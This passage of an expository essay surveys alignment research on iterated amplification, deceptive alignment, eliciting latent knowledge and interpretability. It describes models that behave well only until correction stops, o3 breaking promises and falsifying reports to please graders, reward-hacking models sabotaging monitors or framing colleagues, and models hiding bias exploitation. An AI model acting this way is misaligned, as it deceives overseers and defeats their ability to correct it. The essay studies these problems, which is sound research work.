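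Christiano suggested making the search for failures easier by letting the adversary alter some of the model's internal activity directly, without having to find an input that produces it. Hubinger built on this approach in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which concerns models that do well in training but behave unacceptably on some later input. Verification, a second method, would prove that no input leads to disaster, but nobody can write down exactly what counts as a disaster, and proofs about large networks are extremely hard.

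The third method was transparency, or looking at the model's internal reasoning. Christiano argued that malign failures might be easier to find this way than ordinary mistakes. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, improves a network's score through small, repeated changes. It doesn't improve a part of the network that does nothing during training, so that part can't become intelligent. A malign failure requires intelligence, so it has to use parts that were active in training, and an overseer could look for it there. This narrows the search a good deal. But the same planning ability can serve a good goal in training and a bad one later, so an overseer who finds it still has to work out which goal it serves.

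Christiano's approach needs solutions to informed oversight and worst-case reliability, which he considered hard problems, in addition to the assumption that amplification works. He wrote that he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if either proved impossible. His case for safety therefore depends more on catching bad imitations than on imitation being safe in itself.

### Why training might produce a different goal

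The cube solver with a hidden transmitter is a serious worry mainly if training can give a model aims of its own. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known argument that it can, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches for actions or plans that score well by some standard represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it does not search for ways to do so. Training is itself an optimizer, since it searches for networks that score well, and it may find a network that is an optimizer too. That network will act on its own internal standard, which the developers did not write.

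Their argument that training would favour such networks starts from the variety of tasks. Training can prepare a network with a specific rule for each kind of situation, or it can build a general ability to search and leave the network to find an answer when the situation arises. Suppose training has a total effort P to spend, measured in bits, where each bit halves the remaining options. There are N kinds of situation, each needing a different solution. Building a search ability worth x bits costs f(x), and training divides the rest of its effort among the N situations. The total effort behind each solution is

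(P − f(x))/N + x.

If each bit of search ability takes ten bits to build, so that f(x) = 10x, search is worthwhile only when there are more than ten kinds of situation, and real tasks involve far more than that. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and it leaves out any limit on how much a network can compute when it runs.

Training a model to copy H does not rule out an optimizer inside it, and may even make one more likely. People often act by weighing options against their goals, so a network that predicts people well may have to reproduce something like human judgment, "complete with internal motives". It could then use the same process to pursue goals of its own.

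The learned goal can differ from the intended one because training rewards only behaviour. For example, if an agent is rewarded for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red, then seeking doors and seeking red things earn the same reward. If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, an agent that learned to seek red things will navigate skilfully to the wrong place. Hubinger and colleagues expected many such substitute goals to be simpler than the intended goal, and therefore easier for training to find.

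More varied training would expose a preference for red things, but it might not expose a model that understands its own situation. In a second example, an agent plays five rounds on a small grid. The developers want it to reach corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. They correct its goal only if it misbehaves in one of the first two rounds. An agent that goes straight to B gets there once before they change its goal. An agent that goes to A twice and then to B gets there three times, so a capable agent that knows the rules will behave perfectly until the corrections stop. Researchers worry most about this kind of deceptive model. More training of the same kind would not correct it, because it makes no mistakes during training.

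Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for a model to behave well in training only to avoid correction: its goal must extend beyond the next correction, it must know roughly what its training selects for, and it must expect the threat of correction to end. In 2019 they were certain that existing systems did not contain dangerous optimizers, but did not claim to know whether later ones would. They show how such a model could arise and why good test results would not rule it out, but do not estimate how often training would produce one.

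### Evidence from trained models

The most direct recent evidence concerns models that seem to pursue what their graders reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. A model that aims to do what its developers intend behaves identically to one that aims for a good grade whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed the model's beliefs about the grader.

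Researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded honesty |
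|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that graders reward completion. The 9% is therefore the striking result, because the model could keep its word and mostly did when it believed the grader would reward it for doing so. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify reports to regulators. Even on harmless matters of coding style, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers as the run continued, while its preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little.

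To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority for each model. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat on programming tests. The original model used one feature of coding style 33 percentage points more often when it believed the grader liked it than when it believed the grader disliked it. In the cheating model, the difference was 86 points.

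These results resemble the red doors example, because good grades and good work went together in training and the model learned partly to pursue the grades. They are also relevant to one of the 2019 conditions, since the late model had some idea of what its training selected for and acted on it. They do not show that the model had a long-term goal to protect, because the measurement gives the same result for a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to avoid correction. Only the second would be deceptive in Hubinger's sense. The results also do not show how a finished model behaves after safety training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' summary of the work, gives a reason not to count on safety training to fix the problem. Punishing a model that wants good grades may teach it only that graders also punish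 this particular behaviour.

The evidence that cheating in training leads to broader misalignment is less consistent. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated an Anthropic experiment with four open models. They gave the models programming problems with flawed tests, rewarded them for passing, and then looked for bad behaviour in unrelated situations. When the prompt described the possible cheats and told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most runs. Most models showed some increase in misalignment, mainly interfering with a monitoring system or framing a colleague, but the largest showed very little.

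In another version, the models learned about the cheats from invented documents instead. One run of the smallest model then framed a colleague 65% of the time, and a second run did so 39% of the time. A comparison model with no chance to cheat also became somewhat more misaligned, so cheating may not explain the whole effect. When the researchers combined the documents with the prompt, the largest model learned to cheat, but its misalignment score went down. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found a more regular pattern, with cheating models more misaligned than honest ones on most of its ten measures. The experiments suggest that training can spread bad behaviour well beyond the task that rewarded it, but they aren't yet enough to predict when this will happen.

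All of these models learned from rewards to cheat or to please a grader, whereas pure distillation only copies the answers of H's team. For pure distillation, the case for inner misalignment still depends mainly on the argument about what it takes to predict people. But Christiano's safeguards would add rewards. If the overseer searches for the model's failures and trains the model not to repeat them, the overseer becomes a grader, and a capable model may learn what the overseer checks for instead of coming to share H's aims.

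## Does alignment survive many rounds of training?

A small flaw in one imitation may do little harm. But iterated amplification uses copies of A[n] to train A[n+1], so flaws can pass from one model to the next. The case for the scheme's safety is an induction, a form of argument that establishes a first case and then shows that each case guarantees the next:

1. A[0] is aligned.
2. If A[n] is aligned, so is the team of H and copies of A[n].
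3. If that team is aligned, so is A[n+1], the model that learns to reproduce its answers.
4. So every model in the series is aligned.

The conclusion follows if the second and third premises hold in every round. The second can fail because a team can behave worse than its members. Yudkowsky tends to distrust plans that use many small steps to cross a large gap nobody can cross directly. Christiano agreed that any safe way of amplifying an AI could probably also produce a safe AI without amplification, at great expense, and he thought this was a good reason to expect amplification to be hard.

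Even a reliable training step may fail if it is repeated many times. Suppose each round has a 99% chance of preserving alignment, and later rounds never restore it once it is lost. The chance that alignment survives n rounds is then 0.99ⁿ, which is 82% for 20 rounds and 49% for 70. The scheme may not need 70 rounds, since 20 were enough to imitate a million people in the idealised count given earlier. Developers can also test each new model and retrain it if it fails. If the test catches nine failures in ten, the chance of surviving 70 rounds rises to about 93%. But copies of A[n] do much of the testing, so the test's reliability depends on whether A[n] is still aligned.

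### Aligned for which tasks?

Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, objected in 2018 that the induction leaves out what each model is aligned for. A spam filter is aligned as long as it can only sort messages, but it might not be if it could also influence who sends them. Developers can perhaps show that A[n+1] is as safe as A[n] on the tasks people give A[n], using only the options open to A[n]. But the purpose of amplification is to give A[n+1] harder tasks and more options, so the induction has to cover those too. Armstrong thought this was a different and much harder question.

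He argued that splitting the work makes the problem harder, because whether an action is acceptable often depends on the whole situation. A copy that drives someone to a meeting has to know whether it may run over a pigeon on the way, and the answer changes if the bird is the last male of its species. Giving every copy the full context would defeat the purpose of splitting the work, and developers could write instructions covering every such trade-off only if they had already solved alignment.

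A reader who responded to Christiano's prize in 2018 doubted that even the first round of training would produce an aligned model. Alignment matters most in extreme situations, where a system has great power and the world has become strange, and developers can't easily put A[1] in such a situation to see what it does. It might agree with H on every ordinary question but behave quite differently in extreme situations, and then every later round would start from a misaligned model.

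Christiano needed models only to remain corrigible in such situations. That requires corrigibility to be fairly easy to learn, which he thought probable but far from certain. It also requires methods such as adversarial training to prevent catastrophic failures in unfamiliar situations, and he was less confident of that. Another reader suggested an experiment with a program like AlphaGo Zero, which normally cannot influence the rules that decide who wins. Researchers could give the program some influence over the judge and see whether its training became unstable.

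### How H's choices could train a manipulator

Armstrong also described how manipulation could arise without anyone intending it. H asks several copies of A[n] for a plan, each with a different random starting point, and stops as soon as one plan looks good. The developers then train A[n+1] to produce plans that H accepts, as quickly as possible. Armstrong guessed that a few more rounds of this would produce a model that was extremely good at manipulating H. If H looks for signs of corruption, the process selects for models that appear uncorrupted. An imperfect alignment test similarly selects for models that appear aligned.

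He gave no calculation of how fast this would happen, and it would happen only if some plans succeeded by misleading H in ways that H doesn't notice. He also thought developers could easily patch this particular problem, but he objected that patching known problems gives no assurance that there are no others.

H's position also gets weaker over the rounds. By a late round, H depends on far cleverer copies for summaries and forecasts. The copies can steer H without lying, by choosing which true facts to present and how. A bias that all the copies share would have the same effect even if they didn't conspire. A person in H's role who distrusts later overseers might also deliberately use the copies to steer those overseers.

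Armstrong concluded that the rounds of training amount to a random walk through possible minds, since nobody has specified where the training should end up. In a random walk, nothing corrects a wrong step. Wei Dai pointed out that Armstrong had overlooked corrigibility, which Christiano expects to provide that correction.

### Errors that correct themselves

A simple model shows how strong the pull would have to be. Let E[n] measure how far A[n] departs from what its operators want. Suppose that each round multiplies the existing error by a factor r and adds a new error e:

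E[n+1] = rE[n] + e

If A[0] has no error, then

E[n] = e(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹).

When r is below 1, the error stays below e/(1 − r) however many rounds there are. With e = 1, it stays below 2 if r is 0.5 and below 10 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the error grows without limit. With e = 1, the error after 70 rounds is 70 if r is 1 and almost 7,900 if r is 1.1.

Christiano's June 2017 post *Corrigibility* gives a reason to expect something like r below 1. An agent normally prefers successors that share its own preferences, so if it has a distorted version of its operators' preferences, it will pass on the distortion or make it worse. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the operators' preferences. Even if it is partly wrong about what these are, it knows that the operators would want the mistake corrected. Christiano compared alignment to walking along the bottom of a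 ravine, where small deviations don't matter much, though he thought many people imagined it as walking along a balance beam, where any slip is fatal.

He also thought that an agent could be corrigible without knowing much about human values. It doesn't need a detailed model of people to predict that they want it to stop when they press the off button and don't want it to lie to them. But if the agent accepts correction only because this serves long-term values it shares with its operators, a slight difference in those values could turn it against them.

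For this kind of correction to work, r must be below 1 and the error must stay small enough for the agent to remain corrigible. If r is 0.9 and e is 1, the error would level off near 10 if correction continued. But an agent that stops helping people correct it once its error exceeds 5 would reach that point in the seventh round. One large mistake could also push the error past 5. Christiano acknowledged that some small changes to a mind would destroy its corrigibility, and that developers would have to design agents in which such changes were unlikely. He also granted that learned corrigibility can fail in unfamiliar situations and does not by itself adequately protect against such failures.

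Yudkowsky worried that an AI might seem corrigible while it was less capable than people, then interpret corrigibility in an extreme way once it became more intelligent. In the model, this would mean that r is below 1 in early rounds, when developers can measure it, and above 1 later. Christiano replied that he expected corrigibility to shape how the agent reasoned, rather than be a principle the agent would examine and reinterpret. If so, Yudkowsky's scenario is less likely, but r could still change as the agent became more capable.

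In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Max Harms of MIRI argued that any grander preferences an AI has about the world, even ones people agree with, will necessarily become distorted as the AI repeatedly improves itself. If he is right, developers should not try to carry a full set of human values through this process, but his argument does not show that corrigibility would survive it.

### Can small tasks teach corrigibility?

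In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai doubted that H could pass corrigibility on. People may know how to help someone without taking control away from them but, as with translation, be unable to explain how, or to do it without seeing the whole request. Dai therefore expected security amplification to produce an overseer that reads requests too literally and has little judgment about what the user would want. In the model, splitting requests into small pieces may lower e by keeping attacks out, but raise r because nobody sees enough to notice an inherited mistake.

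Christiano replied that much of what Dai described was a matter of competence. Dai's example was an assistant that, when asked to make some money, secretly hacks a bank because it doesn't know that the user would object. Christiano did not consider this assistant incorrigible, and thought it could still accept correction. He would call it incorrigible if it hid the theft to keep the user from correcting it. Dai accepted that he had misunderstood how Christiano used the word, and added a note to his post.

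This clarification answers only part of Dai's objection. Christiano hoped for a small core of reasoning that becomes more competent as it is amplified and never searches for ways around human control. In one of his examples, a worker should ask for the fastest way to make the user toast corrigibly, not just the fastest way to make it. But he said he did not know exactly what H should do to be corrigible. William Saunders thought that large pieces might produce a competent system with bad intentions, while small pieces might produce a well-meaning system that was not competent enough. He was unsure whether any size in between would avoid both problems.

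### Correction towards a moving target

In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) imagined a valet whose billionaire employer wants to give money to a good charity but has only vague ideas about what makes one good. The valet could emphasise low administrative costs, appeal to the employer's emotions, or stress the needs of the employer's own community. These approaches all fit what the employer already believes, but they lead to different choices. Armstrong argued that a powerful AI in this position must work out what people really value in order to avoid manipulating them. He thought corrigibility adds little once the AI has done that.

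Christiano suggested asking the AI what it was trying to achieve in the conversation. If it said it wanted to change the user's beliefs in a way the user had not agreed to, the user would object and a corrigible AI would stop. An AI with that aim would have to lie or evade the question to pass the test, which is a much clearer failure than subtle influence. But Dai described an AI that passes the test and still does damage. It openly offers to discuss a moral question and answers everything truthfully, but its understanding of moral philosophy is biased and its arguments are very persuasive. The user ends up with a mistaken belief, and the AI has no reason to undo the change because it now serves a user who holds that belief.

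Christiano agreed that the AI should be corrigible to the user as they are now, since otherwise nothing would make it correct itself. He accepted that this leaves room for people's values to drift, but considered that a separate and significantly less urgent problem. Dai thought that small errors about how users want their values to change could snowball. This can happen in the model because E[n] measures only the distance between the AI and its current user. If the user's values shift by 1 in the same direction every round, they have moved by 70 after 70 rounds, even if E[n] never rises above 2.

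### Experiments on repeated training

These arguments do not settle whether errors shrink or grow in practice. Three studies from 2026 repeatedly changed language models or their instructions and got different results.

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, October 2026) used one model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a request with an extra cue, and the student learns to respond the same way without seeing the cue. The updated student then becomes the next teacher. The experiments used 20 harmful requests that the original models did not comply with, and cues, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls", that did not make those models more compliant.

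They then tested the models on 440 other unsafe questions. With the cue "Excellent", Qwen3 14B's compliance rose from 31% to 97%, and Phi-4 14B's from 26% to 94%. This took six passes through the 20 requests for Qwen3 and four for Phi-4, or 120 and 80 rounds, since the teacher changed after every request. The researchers reported the stage at which each model did worst on a smaller set of test questions, so these figures are close to peaks. In another version, where the student wrote the training answers itself, compliance reached only 47–57% with the same cue.

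The effect required a changing teacher. When the original model remained the teacher throughout, compliance did not rise, and ordinary training on that model's safe answers slightly lowered it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the cue slightly changes the first few words of an answer, and that each round builds on the last change. Larger Qwen3 models deteriorated more than smaller ones. Scores for mathematics and following instructions did not fall, so developers who tested only for ability would have missed the problem. Randomly chosen harmless requests did not cause the problem, but the researchers found harmless requests that did by searching with the help of an already misaligned model.

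By contrast, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues tested whether a planted trait grew over repeated rounds of training in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (May 2026). They gave Qwen3 and Llama 3 models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and superstitious optimism, then trained each new model on its predecessor's outputs. In most of the experiments, every round restarted from the original model, so only generated text carried over.

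Under these conditions the traits usually persisted or faded. With enough examples, one trait, a mystical and effusive style, stayed roughly level for 20 rounds. A trait grew by at least 15 points out of 100 in only 12 of the 270 runs that used generated documents. These increases were sensitive to small changes. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model learned from 24 examples, but almost vanished when it learned from 26. But traits grew under a wide range of settings when each round continued from the latest model and trained it to prefer that model's answers over the original's. Restarting from the original model mostly prevented this.

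When a trait fades, the model goes back to behaving like the original. This is reassuring if the trait was harmful, but it would be a failure if developers had planted corrigibility. Larger samples preserved a trait for many rounds, which is more encouraging for amplification.

In the November study, *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six commercial models write their own standing instructions, test them in conversations and decide whether to revise them again, all without changing the models' weights. The study included 54 runs of up to 20 rounds, one of which was continued to 101. Values such as honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing in the instructions. The two Claude models decided to stop in all 18 of their runs, while GPT-4o did so in one of nine.

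But a model's stated values are weak evidence of how it behaves. Stroganov used blind comparisons to check whether revisions meant as improvements had made answers better. For GPT-4o, the judge could not reliably tell the answers apart in any of 20 comparisons. GPT-5.1's revisions made its answers worse in eight of 18 comparisons and better in three, and the model did not detect the decline.

Comparisons within the October and May studies help explain why the results differed. Errors accumulated when each round started from the latest model and also used it as the standard for answers. They mostly did not accumulate when the teacher or the starting model stayed fixed, and in the November study the weights stayed fixed too. But a fixed reference helps only if training pulls models towards it. In the May preference training, the original model supplied the answers to avoid, which pushed each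 new model further from it. This explanation is tentative because the studies used different models and measured different things.

Of the three, the October loop looks most like iterated amplification, with the cue in H's place. But the cue, the word "Excellent", provides no way to reject a bad answer. In one version, Abdel Sadek and colleagues replaced it with a simulated user, and Qwen3's compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64%. They had told this user to be positive and never criticise, so it could not correct errors either. The May experiments with restarts resemble repeated distillation without amplification. In November the models could reject their own drafts, roughly as an overseer might, but the reviewer and the model under review had the same weights, and there was no distillation.

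None of the loops had an independent overseer who grew more capable each round and could find inherited errors, so they do not test Christiano's claim that corrigibility corrects itself. Armstrong had no real objection to the distillation step, but the loops show that it can damage a model's safety without such an overseer. The formula for iterated amplification doesn't specify whether A[n+1] starts from A[n]'s weights or from a fresh model. The May results favour a fresh model, which would still learn from H's team.

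## Can a model know things that questioning will not bring out?

Christiano's scheme needs informed oversight, which is possible only if the team of H and copies of A[n] can find out what A[n+1] has learned. But the team reasons in steps that people can follow, and such steps may not lead to everything a network learns from data. A[n+1] will miss the rest if it learns only from the team's answers, and a rival trained directly on data will then have an advantage. If A[n+1] learns from data too, it will learn things the team does not know.

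By 2020 Christiano was raising this objection himself. He did not find it very plausible that amplification or debate could keep aligning increasingly capable AI on their own, though he still considered amplification by far the best concrete strategy.

### Knowledge that people cannot check

Suppose a model has learned to predict what a woman will say next. People can check each prediction against what she says. To predict well, the model may have built up a detailed picture of what she is thinking, but nobody can check a report of her thoughts in the same way. Christiano called information accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on things they can check turns out to report it correctly too. For instance, a model trained to predict tomorrow might also predict next month. He called all other information inaccessible. A bank statement is accessible, but how much money the customer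 really controls may not be.

People have knowledge of this kind as well. A programmer may sense that some code will be hard to maintain but be able to say little more than that such hunches have usually been right. Splitting the question doesn't help, because there is no chain of reasons to split. An obfuscated argument at least has steps, one of which is wrong. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a hypothetical world that has machine learning but not Newton's mechanics. A network trained on a few hundred days of observations accurately predicts the planets' positions for many days ahead. Astronomers there could check its predictions every night without learning anything about gravity.

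Developers could train the model to answer questions about the woman's thoughts and reward answers that sound plausible and are consistent with each other. But the model could earn the same reward by working out which answer its trainers would find most convincing. Christiano expected this strategy to score at least as well as honesty once models reached about human level, and it might be simpler to learn.

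He thought relying on accessible information alone would also be a serious handicap. A company run entirely on easily measured results would use up whatever it didn't measure, such as its customers' goodwill. To benefit from AI, people need access to one particular fact, which is how well things are really going. A misaligned AI can use everything it knows to pursue whatever long-term goal training happened to give it.

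One reader replied that human reasoning seems to carry over from questions people can check to questions they can't, so an AI's reasoning might too. The main danger would then be an AI that reasons well in pursuit of the wrong goal. Another reader pointed out that correct answers to uncheckable questions are little use if nobody can tell them from incorrect ones.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) stated this worry as a precise problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They wrote the report at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which still works on the problem.

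In their example, an AI runs a vault that protects a diamond. One part of it, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI then searches for actions that lead to footage people like. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The footage would look fine, but the predictor could hardly have predicted it without representing the swap or the tampering somewhere.

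To extract this knowledge, the developers add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. At least two very different reporters would get a perfect score on these cases.

The direct translator puts the predictor's knowledge into words. The predictor might record what is at every point in space, while a person thinks only about whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The translator finds the diamond in the predictor's records and reports which description fits. The human simulator uses only the proposed actions and the footage to work out what a person who saw them would believe. The two agree whenever people would judge correctly, which covers all the training cases. If the camera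 shows a diamond that is no longer there, the translator reports the theft and the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Any mistakes in the training labels favour the simulator, since it would make the same ones.

Christiano and colleagues claimed only that training could produce the simulator, not that it would. They wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they had a "builder" propose one and a "breaker" look for any conceivable situation in which it would fail. Such a counterexample shows that a method is not guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail in practice.

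### Three repairs

The first repair is to get better labels. Someone could operate the vault by hand, try to fool the people watching, and then label the case truthfully. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software and the operator uses one of them. An observer who considers only three others will see nothing wrong, so a reporter that copies this observer will get the case wrong. But a reporter could instead simulate a person who checks all hundred, and it would match the operator's labels while still missing an attack based on physics that no human knows.

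People could learn that physics with the help of AI assistants trained by amplification or debate. Christiano and colleagues assumed that such assistants would work well and report honestly. Even so, training on data may discover some things with much less computing power than science needs. They compared a future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. If the second takes far more computing power to train, the assistants will not have worked out everything the predictor has learned by the time a competitive developer's budget runs out. A reporter that simulates the best-informed person these assistants can produce would then pass every test but miss an attack that relies on what they had not worked out. So amplification could work as intended and still leave the overseer unaware of things the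 model has learned. This depends on the limited budget, since with unlimited computing power the assistants might catch up.

A second fix is to penalise complicated reporters. The simulator has to contain a model of how a person understands the world, while the translator only has to specify where the predictor stores a few concepts. But only the translator's size depends on how the predictor represents the world. Suppose the simulator takes a million lines of code, and the translator takes a thousand if the predictor represents the world as solid objects. If each step down, to molecules, then atoms, then fields, makes the translator 20 times longer, it reaches eight million lines for fields, and the penalty favours the simulator.

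A third repair uses the order in which the predictor computes things. The predictor may compute the theft of the diamond well before it finishes predicting the footage. The translator can then answer early, while the simulator has to wait for the footage, so developers could penalise late answers. This would be a problem if a thief first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal it only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, although the theft is still undecided. A reporter trained to answer as early as possible may learn to answer "safe" at that point.

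"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes penalising computation in general as more promising, because the translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done. The paper could not rule out a clever set of training questions on which answering honestly would take the least computation.

The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for new ideas. One approach in its *ELK prize results* uses pairs of situations with identical footage, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The simulator has to give the same answer to both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn this reward by responding to some other difference between the situations, such as whether a door was open.

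In 2021 ARC hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem was hard. It has since moved from asking models questions to explaining how they compute their answers.

### Explanations as estimates

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the same vault example. Suppose developers knew exactly why the model normally predicts footage of a diamond, which is that the diamond stays where it is. They could raise an alarm whenever the model made the same prediction for a different reason, without questioning the model.

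ARC's *AlgZoo* defines an explanation of a trained model as a mechanistic estimate of its loss, the error score that training reduces. A mechanistic estimate comes from analysing the computation, without assuming that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the programme in 2026, illustrates this by estimating what share of the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. If 60 out of 100 randomly chosen numbers do, sampling suggests 60% for the whole range. A mechanistic estimate starts from an argument that the share should be about half and that knowing the result for one number doesn't help predict it for another. It then corrects only for the 100 numbers checked, which leaves the estimate at almost exactly 50%. The argument might be wrong, but ARC is betting that whenever such an argument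 fails, someone can find a better one that explains why.

In 2025 ARC settled on the concrete goal of outperforming random sampling at understanding what networks output, as *Competing with sampling* describes. Sampling, which means running a network on many inputs and averaging the results, is a poor way to find rare disasters. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million, 1,000 random tests will miss it 99.9% of the time. A deceptive model may also behave well on every test its developers can devise.

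ARC's clearest success so far is on untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of simple layered networks with random weights, without running them. It calculates statistics of each layer's activity from those of the layer before. For wide networks, this is more accurate than sampling, both in theory and in practice. In 2026 ARC opened a public contest to improve on the method. The first task, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, uses networks with eight hidden layers of 256 units. Each network has nine 256 × 256 weight matrices, or about 590,000 weights in total.

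Trained networks are much harder because training has put structure into them. ARC hopes to watch training, note each new structure, and use it to improve an estimate of how often the finished model would cause a catastrophe. Developers would then train the model to lower that estimate. Watching training matters because cryptographers believe that finished code can hide everything about an algorithm except its inputs and outputs, and finished weights might do the same. But according to the 2026 account, ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of using structure to improve an estimate. In AlgZoo, a collection of very small trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, ARC believes it more or less fully understands the smallest, with up to 32 parameters, but larger ones, such as a model with 432, remain unexplained. Work on the alarm for predictions made for the wrong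 reason is mostly on hold because nobody has managed to state the problem as a mathematical conjecture.

When disasters are rare, an estimator can also beat sampling without giving developers any information about them. If the true probability is p and developers run n tests, the average squared error of sampling is about p/n. With p at one in a million and 1,000 tests, that is 10⁻⁹. Always guessing zero gives a squared error of p², or 10⁻¹², which is a thousand times smaller. The talk *Low probability estimation* reports that when ARC tried to estimate such small probabilities in trained models, its methods for looking inside the models beat plain sampling but did worse than the best black-box methods.

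Another difficulty is deciding what an explanation has to cover. A plan to betray the operators later may contribute nothing to a model's performance in training, so an explanation of that performance could leave it out. One critic doubted that ARC could reliably include such plans in its explanations without also covering countless irrelevant details.

Christiano returned to ARC as its executive director in 2026. He gave the programme about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He also thought ARC had a good chance of finding out within a year if the programme was going to fail. He regards it as a backup in case existing methods stop working, and he thinks there is a 20–30% chance that they will before AI is broadly superhuman.

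### Training a model to put activity into words

Other researchers have built activation oracles, which resemble the reporter in the vault. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on a varied set of tasks and found that they matched or beat the best existing interpretability methods on auditing tests. But developers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they already know, so the simulator problem applies directly.

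An oracle's answers also come without any measure of confidence. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, asked four oracles to find a secret word that a model had learned but never said. The best method was to have the oracle score each word on a list of candidates. This requires the auditor to list the possible answers in advance, which nobody could do in the vault case.

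A method from Anthropic does without known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One, the verbaliser, reads the activity at a single point and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, sees only this text and tries to rebuild the activity. Both learn from how close the copy comes. If x is the original activity, x̂ the copy and x̄ the average activity, the score is

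1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²).

Always guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect copy scores 1. For three Claude models, the pairs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This training does not directly reward the verbaliser for telling people what they would believe, because no person judges the descriptions, but it does not reward truth either. A private code would work as well as English if the reconstructor could read it. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French, and the reconstructor's copies of the activity got only slightly worse. The verbaliser also starts with a bias towards plausible stories about the activity, because before the main training it learns from summaries in which another Claude model imagined what a language model reading a passage would be thinking about.

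Editing the descriptions provides some evidence that they reflect real knowledge. In one test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while its instructions said that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, had the reconstructor turn both versions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's own activity. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. But the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

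The researchers also checked 50 points in each of the model's responses for signs that it believed it was being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of the transcripts showed such signs, and in seven of those 10 evaluations the model never voiced the suspicion. The rate in ordinary coding sessions was 4%. The measure fell when the researchers made test questions more realistic, as it should if it tracks the model's belief. But in a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the measure detected less suspicion than the model openly expressed.

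The test closest to the vault used a model trained to exploit 47 supposed biases in how AI systems are graded, and to hide this. The model had learned of these biases from documents about an invented Oxford study. AI auditors with the verbaliser could find the root cause without access to the training data, which auditors using earlier tools had not done reliably. The layer the verbaliser was trained on mattered a great deal, because the output of a verbaliser trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but never the idea that connected them.

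### Are the descriptions invented?

The verbaliser is a language model and can make things up. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four verbalisers that Anthropic had released. Another model compared their descriptions with the text the target model was reading, and judged that the text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims. In one passage, Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

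Yet a reader who saw only the description could pick the passage's true continuation out of ten at least 96% of the time. The training explains how a description can be both inaccurate and informative, since a wrong name that resembles the right one may still help the reconstructor. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and bad writing increased as the copies improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims. They advise trusting broad themes over details, and giving more weight to claims that recur at several points in the text.

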